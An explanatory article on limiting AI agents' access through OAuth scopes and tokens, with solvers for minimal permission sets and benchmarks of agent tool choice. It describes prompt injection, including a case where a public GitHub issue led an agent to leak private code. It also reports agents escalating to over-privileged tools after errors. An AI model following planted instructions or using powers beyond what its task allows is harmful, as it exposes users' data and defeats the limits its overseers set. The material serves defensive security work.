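# How narrowly OAuth scopes and personal access tokens can limit access to online services

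## How software gets permission to use an online account

OAuth 2.0 is the standard that online services commonly use to let outside software act on a person's account without learning the person's password. The software receives an access token, a string that it sends with every request. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions (to read mail, for example) that limit the kinds of request the service will accept. A personal access token also lets software use an account, but the user creates it by hand in the service's settings and gives it to a script. GitHub, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and Slack all give software access through tokens, and many of the permissions they offer cover a whole mailbox, a whole drive or every repository the user can reach.

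AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose each step and call outside services to carry it out, get access in the same way. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, treats an agent that contacts an outside service as another client application. South also notes a difference: a conventional app responds to clicks and forms with requests that its developer wrote in advance, whereas an agent works out its requests as it runs, from loosely worded instructions and from the documents and emails it reads. The person who grants access therefore cannot know beforehand exactly which requests the agent will make.

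An agent might be asked to read one client's email about a contract, save the attachment in one project folder, change one line in one repository through a pull request, and reply to the client. (A repository stores a project's code and its history; a pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it is added.) The agent needs access to only a small part of the mail, files and code. Whether a token can limit it to that part depends on the restrictions supported by each service's API, the set of requests the service accepts from software.

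Before OAuth, people gave an app their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the text of the standard, lists the problems this caused. The app stored the password, typically in clear text, and had full access to the account with no time limit. The owner could revoke one app's access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other app, and a break-in at any app exposed everything the password protected. OAuth 2.0 still included one method that let an app collect a password and exchange it for a token, which *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) forbids.

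### The authorization code flow

An agent that acts for a person normally gets its token through the authorization code flow. Four parties take part: the user, the agent, an authorization server that issues tokens, and a resource server that holds the mail, files or code. One service often runs both servers. (The standard's word for the requesting software is "client", an awkward term when the agent's task also involves a client who writes emails.)

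Beforehand, the developer registers the agent with the service, which assigns it a public identifier and records the address users' browsers should return to. The flow for the mail part of the task then goes like this.

1. The agent sends the user's browser to the authorization server. The request names the agent and the scopes it wants, and adds a random value, `state`, by which the agent can later recognise the answer to its own request. For an invented mail service it might read:

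   `GET /authorize?response_type=code&client_id=contract-agent&scope=mail.read%20mail.send&state=k7Qp`

2. The authorization server establishes who the user is and shows a consent screen that lists the requested access. The user logs in here and nowhere else, so the agent never sees the password.

3. If the user agrees, the server sends the browser back to the agent's registered address with an authorization code. The code does not open the mailbox. Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most and requires the server to refuse a second use.

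4. The agent sends the code straight to the authorization server, without passing through the browser, and proves its own identity if it has a secret to prove it with. Lodderstedt and colleagues require a further safeguard, Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), of apps that cannot keep a secret. The agent invents a random string, sends only a hash of it in the first request, and reveals the string now. A thief who intercepted the code cannot redeem it without the string.

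5. The authorization server returns an access token, usually with its lifetime (3,600 seconds in Hardt's example), and often a refresh token. If the token carries different scopes from those the agent asked for, the server must report which.

6. The agent calls the API with the token in a header:

   ```
   GET /messages/1842
   Authorization: Bearer 9fT2xQ
   ```

The resource server must check that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the request. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion standard on using bearer tokens, defines an "insufficient_scope" error for tokens whose scope is too narrow. The error can name the scope the agent lacks.

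7. When the access token expires, the agent sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token without troubling the user. It may ask for the same scopes or fewer, and never for one that the user did not originally grant.

The consent screen and the authorization server determine what access the token can grant. Once the agent is running, only the resource server's check on each call limits what it can reach in the account. The server makes that check using just the token and the request, without access to the user's instructions. If `mail.read` covers both the client's message and the user's letters from a doctor, the server will return either.

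Many agents reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on the same flow. A tool server can tell the agent's software which scopes a request needs, and the software should then ask for those. If the server doesn't specify any, the software requests every scope in the server's published list, which may include more access than the agent needs. The resulting token is good only for that tool server, which must not pass it on. A tool server that works on GitHub repositories needs a second credential for GitHub itself, and South noted in 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised how the server gets one. The second credential sets the outer limit on what can happen to the code, however narrow the first token is. Authorization is also optional in MCP. A tool server that talks to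 the agent over its local input and output streams should skip the flow and read its credentials from its environment, where users often put a personal access token.

### What the standard fixes about scopes

"The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework" (Hardt) specifies the format of scopes but leaves their meaning almost entirely open. An app requests scopes as a list of space-separated, case-sensitive strings in any order, and each string adds to the access requested. The authorization server may ignore some or all of the requested scopes, but it must tell the app if the access granted differs from the request. If the app names no scope, the server either applies a default set or returns an error.

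Each service chooses its scope names and decides what they cover. Jones and Hardt note that no central registry of scopes exists. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft intended to replace the 2012 standard, also defines no scope values. Two services could both offer a scope called `read` that covers a single folder on one and the entire account on the other. Each service also decides how its resource server matches a token to a request.

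Scopes can only add access, so a user can grant an app "all mail except my doctor's" only if the service has defined a scope for it. The syntax does allow narrow scopes. One of Jones and Hardt's sample scopes, from a protocol for online video, specifies a television channel and the permitted age ratings. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that services restrict each token to particular resources and actions and check both on every request. However, a service can conform to the 2012 standard without following this recommendation, even if its narrowest mail scope covers the whole mailbox.

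### Three kinds of token

The flow above produces a user's OAuth token. Personal access tokens and the tokens that services issue to installed apps serve a similar purpose but have different limits. GitHub issues all three, and its documentation shows how much they differ.

| | User's OAuth token | Personal access token | Installed app's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it comes about | The user approves a consent screen | The user creates it in the account settings | An owner or administrator installs the app, which then requests tokens with its private key |
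| Who appears to act | The user | The user | The app's own bot account |
| Outer limit | The user's own access, cut down by scopes | The user's own access, cut down by scopes or permissions | The repositories chosen at installation and the app's permissions |
| Lifetime on GitHub | Until someone revokes it | The user's choice, including no expiry | One hour |

A personal access token involves no consent screen or registered app, so the service can check whose token it is but not who or what is using it. GitHub tells users to treat these tokens like passwords. GitHub's older "classic" tokens can access every repository their owner can, while its newer fine-grained tokens can be limited to chosen repositories.

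An installed app can narrow its own access before each job. When it requests a token, it can list up to 500 repositories and the permissions the token should have, and GitHub will not issue permissions beyond those the app already holds. An agent with access to forty repositories could therefore carry out the contract task with a token for one. The token expires after an hour, but the app remains installed and can request another.

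Microsoft distinguishes between delegated and application permissions. Delegated permissions let software act as a signed-in user, with no more access than that user has. Application permissions let it act as itself, often across a whole organisation. In Hardt's standard, software acting as itself uses the client credentials flow, in which it presents its own credentials and no user takes part. It can then access resources it controls, or others arranged earlier with the authorization server.

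Delegated access is limited by the user's own rights as well as by the token's scopes. GitHub gives the example of a token with an organisation-administrator scope, which grants nothing if the token's holder does not own the organisation. Application access has no such limit, but it is not always broader. An app installed on a single repository can do less than a delegated token with all of a senior engineer's access, whereas an application permission to read mail across a company far exceeds any one employee's access. Delegated tokens also make it harder to tell from records whether the user or the software acted. South objects that agents often act indistinguishably from their users, and wants services to identify the agent separately from the person it represents.

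### Why unused permissions matter

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so a thief who copies an agent's token can do everything the agent could do with it. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend binding each token to a cryptographic key that the sender must prove it has, which makes a stolen token useless without the key. Binding does not stop the rightful holder from making calls it shouldn't.

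In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in content an agent reads, and the text leads the agent to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The service cannot distinguish the resulting calls from those the user wanted, so the attacker can use every permission the agent has but does not need for the task.

The contract task begins with an email from outside, which could contain planted instructions. If the token also lets the agent read other mail and send to any address, those instructions could cause it to forward other clients' correspondence to a stranger.

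The usual principle for granting access is least privilege, which means software should have only the access its work requires. In 2012, Hardt asked apps to request the minimal scope necessary, and Lodderstedt and colleagues set the target at the minimum for "the particular application or use case". Setting one minimum for a whole application works if the app has one function, but an agent that answers mail in the morning and edits code in the afternoon would get far more access than either job needs. South similarly considers authorizing flexible agents in advance to be at odds with least privilege.

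### Four ways a grant can be narrow

A grant is the set of scopes that a token holds, together with any limits on which objects the token can access and for how long. (Hardt uses "authorization grant" differently, to mean the code or other credential that an app exchanges for a token.) Four questions help in judging how narrow that access is.

- Which methods does it allow? A method is one kind of request that an API offers, such as "send a message", and a single scope often covers several.
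- Which objects can those methods touch? An object is a particular file, message, channel or repository.
- Which arguments can a call carry? Arguments are the values the agent supplies, such as a recipient's address, the text of a reply or the new wording of a line.
- For how long does it last? The access token's expiry gives only part of the answer, since a one-hour token that the agent can refresh indefinitely is in effect a permanent one.

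In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) criticize scopes for restricting the kind of action (the operator) but not the values it acts on (the operands). A user who wants an agent to transfer $100 to Bob must grant permission to make transfers, and that permission does not specify the amount or the recipient. In their simulation, authorization by operator allowed every call that kept the permitted action but changed the amount or recipient.

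The criticism that scopes cannot limit access to particular objects is too sweeping. GitHub's installed apps can hold tokens for named repositories, and Google Drive has a scope that works file by file. The criticism is much stronger for an operation's other arguments, because neither of those limits controls what the agent writes in the repository or file. Sharma and colleagues add that some values do not exist when the user grants access. No scope fixed in advance can specify the amount meant by "a quarter of my balance", because it depends on the balance the bank reports at the time.

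### The authority the contract task needs

Applying the four questions to the contract task gives a short list. In the third row, "branch" means a separate copy of the code's history on which the agent can work, and "commit" means to record a change there.

| Step | Methods | Objects | Arguments | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the email | Read a message; download its attachment | The client's message about the contract | The identifiers of that message and attachment | Once |
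| Save the attachment | Create a file | The project folder | The attachment, unaltered, and a file name | Once |
| Change the line | Read a file; create a branch; commit; open a pull request | One repository, and one file in it | The new text of one line | Until the pull request is open |
| Reply | Send a message | The same email conversation | The client's address as sole recipient; a text about the contract | Once |

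Nothing here calls for deleting mail, sharing the folder, merging the pull request or writing to anyone else.

The first row applies only when someone has pointed the agent to the right message. An agent that has to find the message itself also needs to search, and an ordinary search runs over the whole mailbox. In the last row, the user can fix the recipient in advance but not the text, because the agent cannot write the reply until it has read the email.

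## Finding the smallest set of permissions that covers a task

To turn a list of what a task needs, like the one for the contract task, into a request for access, the developer writes down every method the task calls, looks up which scopes allow each method, and picks the set of scopes that covers them all while allowing as little else as possible. Google tells developers to choose the most narrowly focused scope possible, but they can follow this advice only if they can tell which scope that is.

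The developer of an ordinary app can see which API methods it calls by reading its code. For an agent, someone has to predict its requests or make it submit a plan before it receives access.

Documentation often lists alternative scopes for the same task. Okta's *Scopes for Google Calendar connector cards*, a help page from a company that manages logins, lists either `calendar` or `calendar.events` for deleting an event, and either `calendar` or `calendar.readonly` for reading all calendars. The service's own reference is also worth checking because it may include a narrower scope. Google's *public class CalendarScopes extends Object*, a reference page for programmers, describes a scope that lets an app see only the list of calendars a user subscribes to.

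Picking the set that allows the least is harder, because "least" needs a definition.

### Footprint and minimality

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives one that relies only on the tables that services publish. For a scope *s*, *M*(*s*) is the set of methods that *s* allows. A task *T* is the set of methods it calls, and a grant *F* is a set of scopes. The footprint of a grant, *A*(*F*), contains every method that any of its scopes allows:

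```
A(F) = the union of M(s) over all scopes s in F

F is sufficient for T     if  T ⊆ A(F)
F is smaller than G       if  A(F) ⊂ A(G)
```

A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant permits a smaller set of methods. The number and names of the scopes in a grant do not matter.

The mail part of the contract task is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the invented mail service offers seven methods and three scopes.

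| Scope | Methods it allows |
|---|---|
| `mail.read` | Get message, get attachment, search |
| `mail.send` | Send |
| `mail.modify` | Get message, get attachment, search, send, save draft, label, delete |

The task calls three methods: get message, get attachment and send. Either `mail.read` or `mail.modify` allows the agent to get the message and the attachment, and either `mail.send` or `mail.modify` allows it to send. Only two sufficient grants have no redundant scope, {`mail.modify`} and {`mail.read`, `mail.send`}. The first has a footprint of all seven methods. The second has a footprint of four, all of which `mail.modify` also allows, so it is the only minimal grant. Because the minimal grant has two scopes and the other has one, a user who picked the grant with the shorter consent screen would pick the broader one.

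Even the minimal grant allows more than the task needs. Someone has already pointed the agent to the client's message, so it doesn't need to search, but this service has no scope that allows reading without searching. Choosing scopes more carefully therefore can't remove the extra access.

### Solving for the cheapest set

Real catalogues are too large to do this by eye. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) automate it as part of a system that also checks the agent's calls. They collected the methods and scopes of ten widely used applications from the official documentation and arranged each application's scopes in a hierarchy, where one scope goes above another if it allows all the same methods and more. If several scopes could go above, the algorithm chooses the one with the fewest methods, so that each step up the hierarchy adds as little as possible.

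The resulting hierarchies often don't match the scope names. In Google Calendar, `calendar.events.public.readonly` and `calendar.events.owned.readonly` each allow more methods than `calendar.events.readonly`, despite their narrower-sounding names. These two scopes also allow exactly the same methods as each other, although one applies to public events and the other to events the user owns. Similarly, in Microsoft's Outlook, `Mail.Read` is not beneath `Mail.ReadWrite` in the hierarchy, even though its name suggests it should be.

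Once the scopes are arranged in a hierarchy, combining the narrowest scope for each method works if the scopes that allow any given method form a single chain, each containing the next. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods don't meet this condition, because scopes on separate branches can authorize them. For example, the method that returns a calendar's title and settings accepts `calendar.readonly` or `calendar.calendars.readonly`. When there are separate branches, choosing scopes one method at a time can grant more access than the task needs. Suppose a task uses two methods, *a* and *b*. One scope allows *a* and three unrelated methods, another allows *b* and three more, and a third allows *a*, *b* and three others. The narrowest scopes for *a* and *b* together allow eight methods, whereas the third scope alone allows five.

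Zhu and colleagues therefore choose all the scopes at once with an integer linear program, a standard way to find the combination of yes-or-no choices that minimizes a chosen quantity while meeting a set of conditions. Each scope *v* gets a variable *x*(*v*), which is 1 if the grant includes the scope and 0 if not.

```
minimise      Σ cost(v) · x(v)     over all scopes v

subject to    Σ x(v) ≥ 1           for each method i in the task,
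                                   summing over every scope v that is
                                   listed for i or sits above one that is

              x(v) ∈ {0, 1}
```

For each method the task needs, the grant must include at least one scope that allows it. A scope's weight is the number of methods it allows, though a developer can substitute another measure. In the mail example, `mail.read` has a weight of 3, `mail.send` 1 and `mail.modify` 7, so the solver returns `mail.read` and `mail.send`, with a total weight of 4. If the agent already holds some scopes and its plan changes, the solver fixes the variables for those scopes at 1 and finds the addition with the lowest total weight.

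The solver does not always return the grant with the smallest footprint, because its objective adds up the number of methods in each scope and so counts a method twice if two chosen scopes both allow it. Suppose one scope allows *a*, *c* and *d*, another allows *b*, *c* and *d*, and a third allows all five methods from *a* to *e*. For a task that needs *a* and *b*, the first two scopes together allow four methods but are counted as six. The solver therefore returns the third scope, which counts as five, and the agent receives *e* unnecessarily. A developer who wants the smallest footprint can instead minimize the number of distinct methods in the whole grant.

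The size of the problem depends on the service. The table gives Zhu and colleagues' measurements for six of the ten catalogues. Height is the number of layers in a hierarchy, so a service whose scopes don't contain one another has a height of 1.

| Application | Methods | Scopes | Greatest height | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 79 | 10 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Google Calendar | 37 | 17 | 5 | 5.0 |
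| Google Drive | 58 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Outlook mail | 44 | 8 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Slack | 247 | 84 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Dropbox | 120 | 13 | 1 | 1.0 |

Slack has roughly three methods for every scope and Gmail roughly eight. Slack's scopes barely overlap, so most methods are covered by only one scope and there is little to optimise. Gmail's overlap heavily, and its broad scopes include the narrower ones, so an agent can easily end up with a broad one. Scopes that don't overlap are easier to search but not necessarily narrower. Dropbox's don't overlap at all, but they divide 120 methods among only 13 scopes, so the smallest set of scopes that covers a task will often permit many methods the task never calls.

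### Tasks with no single smallest grant

Suppose the mail service adds a fourth scope, `mail.reply`, which allows get message, get attachment, send and save draft. It covers the contract task's mail by itself. Its footprint has four methods, as does that of {`mail.read`, `mail.send`}, but `mail.reply` adds drafts to what the task needs, while the pair adds search. Neither footprint contains the other, so both grants are minimal and neither is smaller. MiniScope's solver would score both at 4 and return either one. Most people would prefer `mail.reply`, because planted instructions can do more harm with a mailbox search than with a draft, but the method counts don't measure harm.

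Xu measured how often this happens, using the authorization tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Google's table covers 23,852 methods in 517 APIs, and 46% of the methods list more than one acceptable scope. One method has 73 alternatives. Microsoft's table covers Graph, the common API for mail, files, users and devices in Microsoft 365. It links 919 named permissions to endpoints, which are combinations of an address and a request type and are equivalent to Google's methods. The table has 22,305 entries when work accounts, personal accounts and software acting as itself are counted separately.

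Neither table lists tasks, so Xu generated tasks from how each API groups its methods. Each Google task consists of all the methods for one type of resource, and each Graph task consists of the endpoints whose addresses begin with the same two parts. A program then found every minimal sufficient grant for each task.

On Graph, 29.8% of the 493 tasks for delegated access to work accounts had no unique smallest set of permissions, nor did 30.7% of the 450 tasks for application access. The rate for personal accounts was 33.3%, but on only 24 tasks. On Google, the rate was 3.2% of 2,822 tasks, and random combinations of methods from the same API gave similar rates, between 3.4% and 4.0%. Xu attributes the difference between Graph and Google to Google's finer-grained scopes within each service. Many of the affected tasks share the same set of competing grants. For example, the 90 on Google involve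 only 24 such sets, so a developer's choice between grants for one task often applies to others.

In BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, a task that only reads a project's metadata has two minimal grants, each consisting of a single scope.

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |
| Other methods | 142 | 504 |
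| Google services reached | 10 | 27 |

An agent with `bigquery` could be tricked into altering or deleting data, but only in a limited part of the account. With `cloud-platform.read-only`, it could change much less but read far more. `bigquery` is therefore the better choice if the main danger is a leak, and the read-only scope is better if the main danger is damage to the data. The read-only scope still allows 61 methods counted as writes, though some may be harmless, because Xu inferred which methods write from the type of web request they use, after setting aside known exceptions. Treating every request other than a plain fetch as a write barely changed the overall results.

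Competing grants can differ widely in how many operations they allow. One minimal grant for editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel allows 6 operations, while another allows 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, one grant allows 248 operations and another allows 12,247. These are extreme cases. Counting each set of competing grants once, the widest grant typically allowed twice as many operations as the narrowest on Google and a little over three times as many on Microsoft Graph. But for delegated access to work accounts, the ratio exceeded ten in 27.5% of sets.

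A service could remove the ambiguity by adding scopes. If two different grants both cover a task, the methods they share also cover it, and a scope for exactly those methods would be smaller than either grant. In the mail example, that scope would allow only the methods the task needs: get message, get attachment and send. Until such a scope exists, someone has to choose between the grants. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. That person should make the choice, because it depends on what the account holds and which losses its owner could repair.

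### What Microsoft's privilege levels leave out

Microsoft assigns almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but these levels often can't be used to rank competing minimal grants. Xu gave each grant the level of its highest-level permission, as agent benchmarks do. Two competing minimal grants had the same level in 67.4% of cases for delegated work access and 74.4% for application access.

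One such case is listing and creating OAuth permission grants, the records of which apps may do what. Two permissions allow this: `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 355 endpoints, and `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 11. Both are rated level 4. That may fairly reflect how dangerous each one is, since software that can create permission grants can give other software new access, but the rating gives an administrator no reason to choose the narrower permission.

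The ties arise mainly because four levels are too few to rank 919 permissions, not because the grants are incomparable. Xu ran the same test on pairs in which one grant contained the other, so that a correct order existed, and the levels still tied about 61% of them. When each distinct pair was counted once, comparable and incomparable pairs tied at nearly the same rate. The levels are useful for spotting a permission that needs scrutiny, but they are a poor basis for choosing between two that do the same job. Microsoft also marks which permissions require an administrator's consent, and that mark sometimes breaks the tie. It differed in 148 of the 565 competing pairs for delegated work access, including 90 in which the levels were equal.

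A finer score would not settle which grant is smallest either. Xu scored each grant on four measures: how many operations it allows, how many of them change something, how many services it reaches, and whether it touches administrative functions. At least two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of the competing pairs on Google, and for 15.7% and 23.4% in the two main Graph modes. Any single score has to weight these measures, and a reader cannot see the weights.

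### How well models choose permissions

An agent's developer might let a language model choose the scopes. Zhu and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving five models a task's list of methods and the table of scopes for each method, and asking for the smallest sufficient set. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver on 70–83% of requests. Two open models, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B, matched it on 20–34%. Errors were most common where the scope hierarchy was deep, as in Google Calendar and Drive, and where a request involved several applications. The three commercial models seldom chose too little access. On requests across several applications, GPT-5's grants allowed on average 1.12 times as many methods as the solver's, and Gemini's allowed 1.49 times as many.

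Newer models have since replaced all five, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The economic argument against using a model for this task remains more relevant. Sending the scope tables for several applications took about 50,000 extra tokens and cost about $0.063 per request, while an ordinary program can compute the answer on a laptop.

In 2026 Xu tested six frontier models, each from a different vendor, on an easier version of the problem. For 285 Graph tasks, each model saw a shuffled list that mixed the minimal grants with larger ones. All of them were sufficient, and the instruction was to pick the one that gave the least additional authority. Over 1,708 decisions the models chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time. They did less well at choosing among the minimal grants:

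- They picked the grant with the fewest operations in 74.1% of decisions.
- They picked one that was smallest on all four measures at once in 66.7%. Some lists contained no such grant, so a perfect chooser would not have reached 100% either.
- In 22.1%, they picked a grant that another option equalled or beat on every measure. No view about which risks matter more would justify those choices.

The 99.0% and the 70–83% from 2025 come from different kinds of test, so the gap between them isn't evidence of progress. Zhu's models had to put together a set of scopes themselves and could request too little access, while Xu's chose from a list on which every option worked. Zhu and colleagues also marked a model down for any answer costlier than the solver's. The closest counterpart in Xu's results is the 74.1%, but it comes from different tasks on a different service.

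In a separate experiment, every option was minimal. Models that saw only the permission names picked the narrowest option in 54.6% of decisions. When Xu added the number of operations each grant allowed, the figure rose to 79.9%. With that information, three of the six models picked the narrowest almost every time, and the other three did so between 53.1% and 76.5% of the time. A developer who does let a model choose should at least give it these counts.

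### How agents behave when they already hold the access

Xu told the models to choose the least authority. Agents in practice usually get no such instruction, and two benchmarks published in 2026 tested how they behave without it. Both measure which tool an agent uses after it has been granted access to several.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on email, online-shopping and file-management requests. It ranked capabilities in five levels, from observing up to bulk and administrative control, and hid the levels from the models. In one part, the model chose among 20 skills, which are written guides that each describe a kind of job and its limits. In the other, the model received the right skill, with its limits in plain language, and chose the tools. The models failed on 35.5–52.7% of the skill choices and 45.2–66.6% of the tool choices. For most models, nearly all the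 tool-choice failures came from choosing a tool that was too powerful, and the rest were empty or unreadable answers.

The wording of the request made a large difference. When it nearly spelled out the necessary authority, the models chose the wrong skill only 3.3–16.7% of the time. When a broader tool was more convenient because it needed fewer details filled in, they failed on 75.0–97.8% of tool choices. Li and colleagues deliberately made the broad tools more convenient, so the rates show how models choose in that situation but are little evidence of how often a working agent encounters it. The design is plausible, though, because a method that acts on a whole mailbox tends to need fewer arguments than one that acts on a single message.

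*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each gives an agent six tools that can all finish the job, three with ordinary privileges and three with more. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in a personnel system. It can use the normal form, with its checks and notifications, or write directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a server down for maintenance. Yang and colleagues counted how often the agent used a higher-privilege tool within five turns, before it had tried every ordinary one.

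Six of the eleven models chose tools with more access than the task needed in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Many of these choices followed errors. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after one ordinary tool had failed in 13 more, and after two had failed in another 35. General safety training did not reliably help. A method that taught two small models to refuse harmful requests slightly lowered one model's rate of over-privileged choices but raised the other's from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at over-privileged choices worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

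In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios on eight models and added a note to each tool's description giving its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The notes cut premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On four models, however, most of that reduction was only a delay. The agent tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one, although retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. Combining the notes with an instruction to prefer the least privilege worked better. On Qwen3.5-397B, the combination raised the share of scenarios completed without any powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

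The rerun also shows how much these rates depend on the test setup. Parkinson and colleagues measured a rate of 12.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Yang and colleagues had found 55.9%. A model with a low rate may still fail to complete most tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a premature switch in 1.5% of the rerun's scenarios but completed only 19.9% of them, because it usually stopped after the errors and reported the problem, which is good for security but leaves the user's work undone.

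*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports a weaker result from training. A model trained for least privilege on other tasks scored 45.0% on ToolPrivBench, compared with 45.2% before training. With a prompt that drew attention to privilege, the trained model scored 37.9% and the original scored 41.2%.

None of these methods brings the weaker models close to zero, which is a strong reason to decide which permissions to grant before the agent starts. An agent cannot fall back on deleting mail after an error if its token does not allow deletion. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that something other than the model must enforce the limits, because the models they tested were shown the limits and exceeded them anyway.

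Both benchmarks also rely on a known right answer. Li and colleagues built their levels so that each request had one lowest sufficient skill, and reviewers of ToolPrivBench removed scenarios with ambiguous differences in privilege. This is reasonable for testing restraint, but it means that neither benchmark covers the choice between two minimal grants, which Xu found in nearly a third of the Graph tasks.

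### What a count of methods misses

Xu's rates describe the published tables, not agents' daily work. The tasks are based on how Google and Microsoft group their methods, and no public record shows how often real agents need those combinations of methods. An agent that mostly reads mail and updates calendars could run into the problem more often than the tables suggest, or almost never.

A more serious limitation is that a footprint, *M*(*s*), lists only methods, not the objects they can act on or the arguments they can take. Xu's measurements and MiniScope's solver share this limitation because they use the same definition. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege for agents has to apply at several levels, including the choice of tool, the arguments of each call (the file, recipient or amount), the data returned, and any authority an agent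 passes to another agent.

Two Google Calendar scopes show how this can reverse a ranking. Google says `calendar.events` lets software view and edit events on all of a user's calendars, while `calendar.events.owned` covers events on calendars the user owns. In the hierarchy that Zhu and colleagues built, `calendar.events.owned` is the broader scope because it allows every method that `calendar.events` does, plus some further actions for owners. For a task that either scope covers, a solver that counts methods will choose `calendar.events`, and the agent will be able to edit events on colleagues' shared calendars as well as the user's own. Someone who cares more about those calendars than about a few extra methods should override that choice. Xu notes that comparing limits on objects as well could only increase the number of pairs that no rule can rank, so the rates of 3.2% and roughly 30%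 are probably too low.

When an assistant works with code, limiting which repositories it can reach can matter more than limiting which operations it can perform. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that must summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository, which takes two read-only tools. A classic personal access token with GitHub's `repo` scope gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. Cutting the 40 tools to the two it needs would remove 95% of them, but the assistant could still read the issues in all the user's other repositories.

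## Giving an agent access to code on GitHub

In the contract task, the agent has to change one line in one GitHub repository through a pull request. It could do this with a classic personal access token, a fine-grained personal access token or a token from an installed GitHub App. Of these, a classic token usually gives the agent the most unnecessary access.

### Classic tokens and the `repo` scope

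Classic tokens use the same scopes as OAuth apps. Software that works on private code needs `repo`, which GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* describes as full access to public and private repositories. It lets software read and write code, manage collaborators and set up webhooks, which are automatic messages GitHub sends to an outside address when something happens in a repository. The scope also covers some resources that belong to an organisation, including projects and team memberships.

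GitHub's narrower scopes include `repo:status`, which lets a testing service mark a commit as passed or failed without seeing the code, and `public_repo`, which excludes private repositories. But GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* confirms that no scope lets software read private code without also letting it change the code. An app that only displays private code must therefore request permission to change it. Avisi Apps' *Github OAuth scopes* gives customers this reason for Git for Confluence, which shows code on wiki pages, requesting `repo`.

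The scope can't be limited to one repository because GitHub never defined a version that names a repository, although the OAuth standard allows one. It covers whatever repositories the user's account can access, so if the user joins another project next year, a token made today can reach that too, unless the organisation blocks it.

A user can limit a classic token by creating it from a second account that has access to only one private repository, though someone then has to maintain that account. The token can't reach any other private code, and if the account has only read access to the repository, the agent can't write to it even with the `repo` scope.

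### Fine-grained personal access tokens

In October 2022, GitHub released a preview of fine-grained tokens, which let the user choose a token's repositories and permissions separately.

- The resource owner is a single user or organisation. The token can't reach private resources that belong to anyone else.
- The repositories can be all of that owner's or only the ones the user selects.
- The permissions each cover one area, such as issues, code or webhooks, and most have separate read and write levels. In July 2026 GitHub listed 29 for repositories, 28 for organisations and 20 for the user's own account.
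- The expiry date can be as close as the next day. In the preview every fine-grained token expired, but GitHub now also allows tokens that never do, unless an organisation or enterprise sets a maximum lifetime.

These permissions can set limits that `repo` can't. GitHub's example at the launch was a token that can read issues but nothing else, not even the code. However, a token has the same permissions for all its selected repositories, so an agent that should read one repository and write to another needs two tokens. Each user can have up to 50 tokens. Every fine-grained token can also read all public repositories on GitHub, regardless of which repositories the user selects. This reveals no secrets, but an agent can come across planted instructions in any public repository.

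An organisation can require one of its owners to approve each token that targets it. The user can include a justification with the request. Until an owner approves it, the token can read only public resources. GitHub automatically approves requests from owners. It turned the approval requirement on by default when it made fine-grained tokens generally available in March 2025. GitHub's *Personal access tokens*, a reference page for organisations, describes how a GitHub App can list the waiting requests, so a company that gets many can use a program to sort them.

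A developer who wants users to create the right token can send them a link that fills in most of the form. For the contract task, the link would set these values:

```
name=Contract+change
target_name=example-org
expires_in=1
contents=write
pull_requests=write
```

GitHub provides no link parameter for selecting repositories, so the user has to select them by hand. This choice matters more than any other if something goes wrong.

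### A public issue that exposed private code

In May 2025 researchers at Invariant Labs, a security company, showed how an agent with a broad GitHub token could leak private data. In their scenario, the token gave the agent access to all of a user's repositories, one public and the others private. The attacker only had to open an issue on the public repository, which anyone with a GitHub account can normally do, and include instructions for the agent. When the user asked the agent to look through the open issues, the agent followed those instructions, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request on the public one.

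A fine-grained token limited to the public repository would have prevented this leak. GitHub would have refused the agent's request for private data, no matter what instructions the issue contained. The agent could still have followed other planted instructions, such as one to add harmful code to the public repository.

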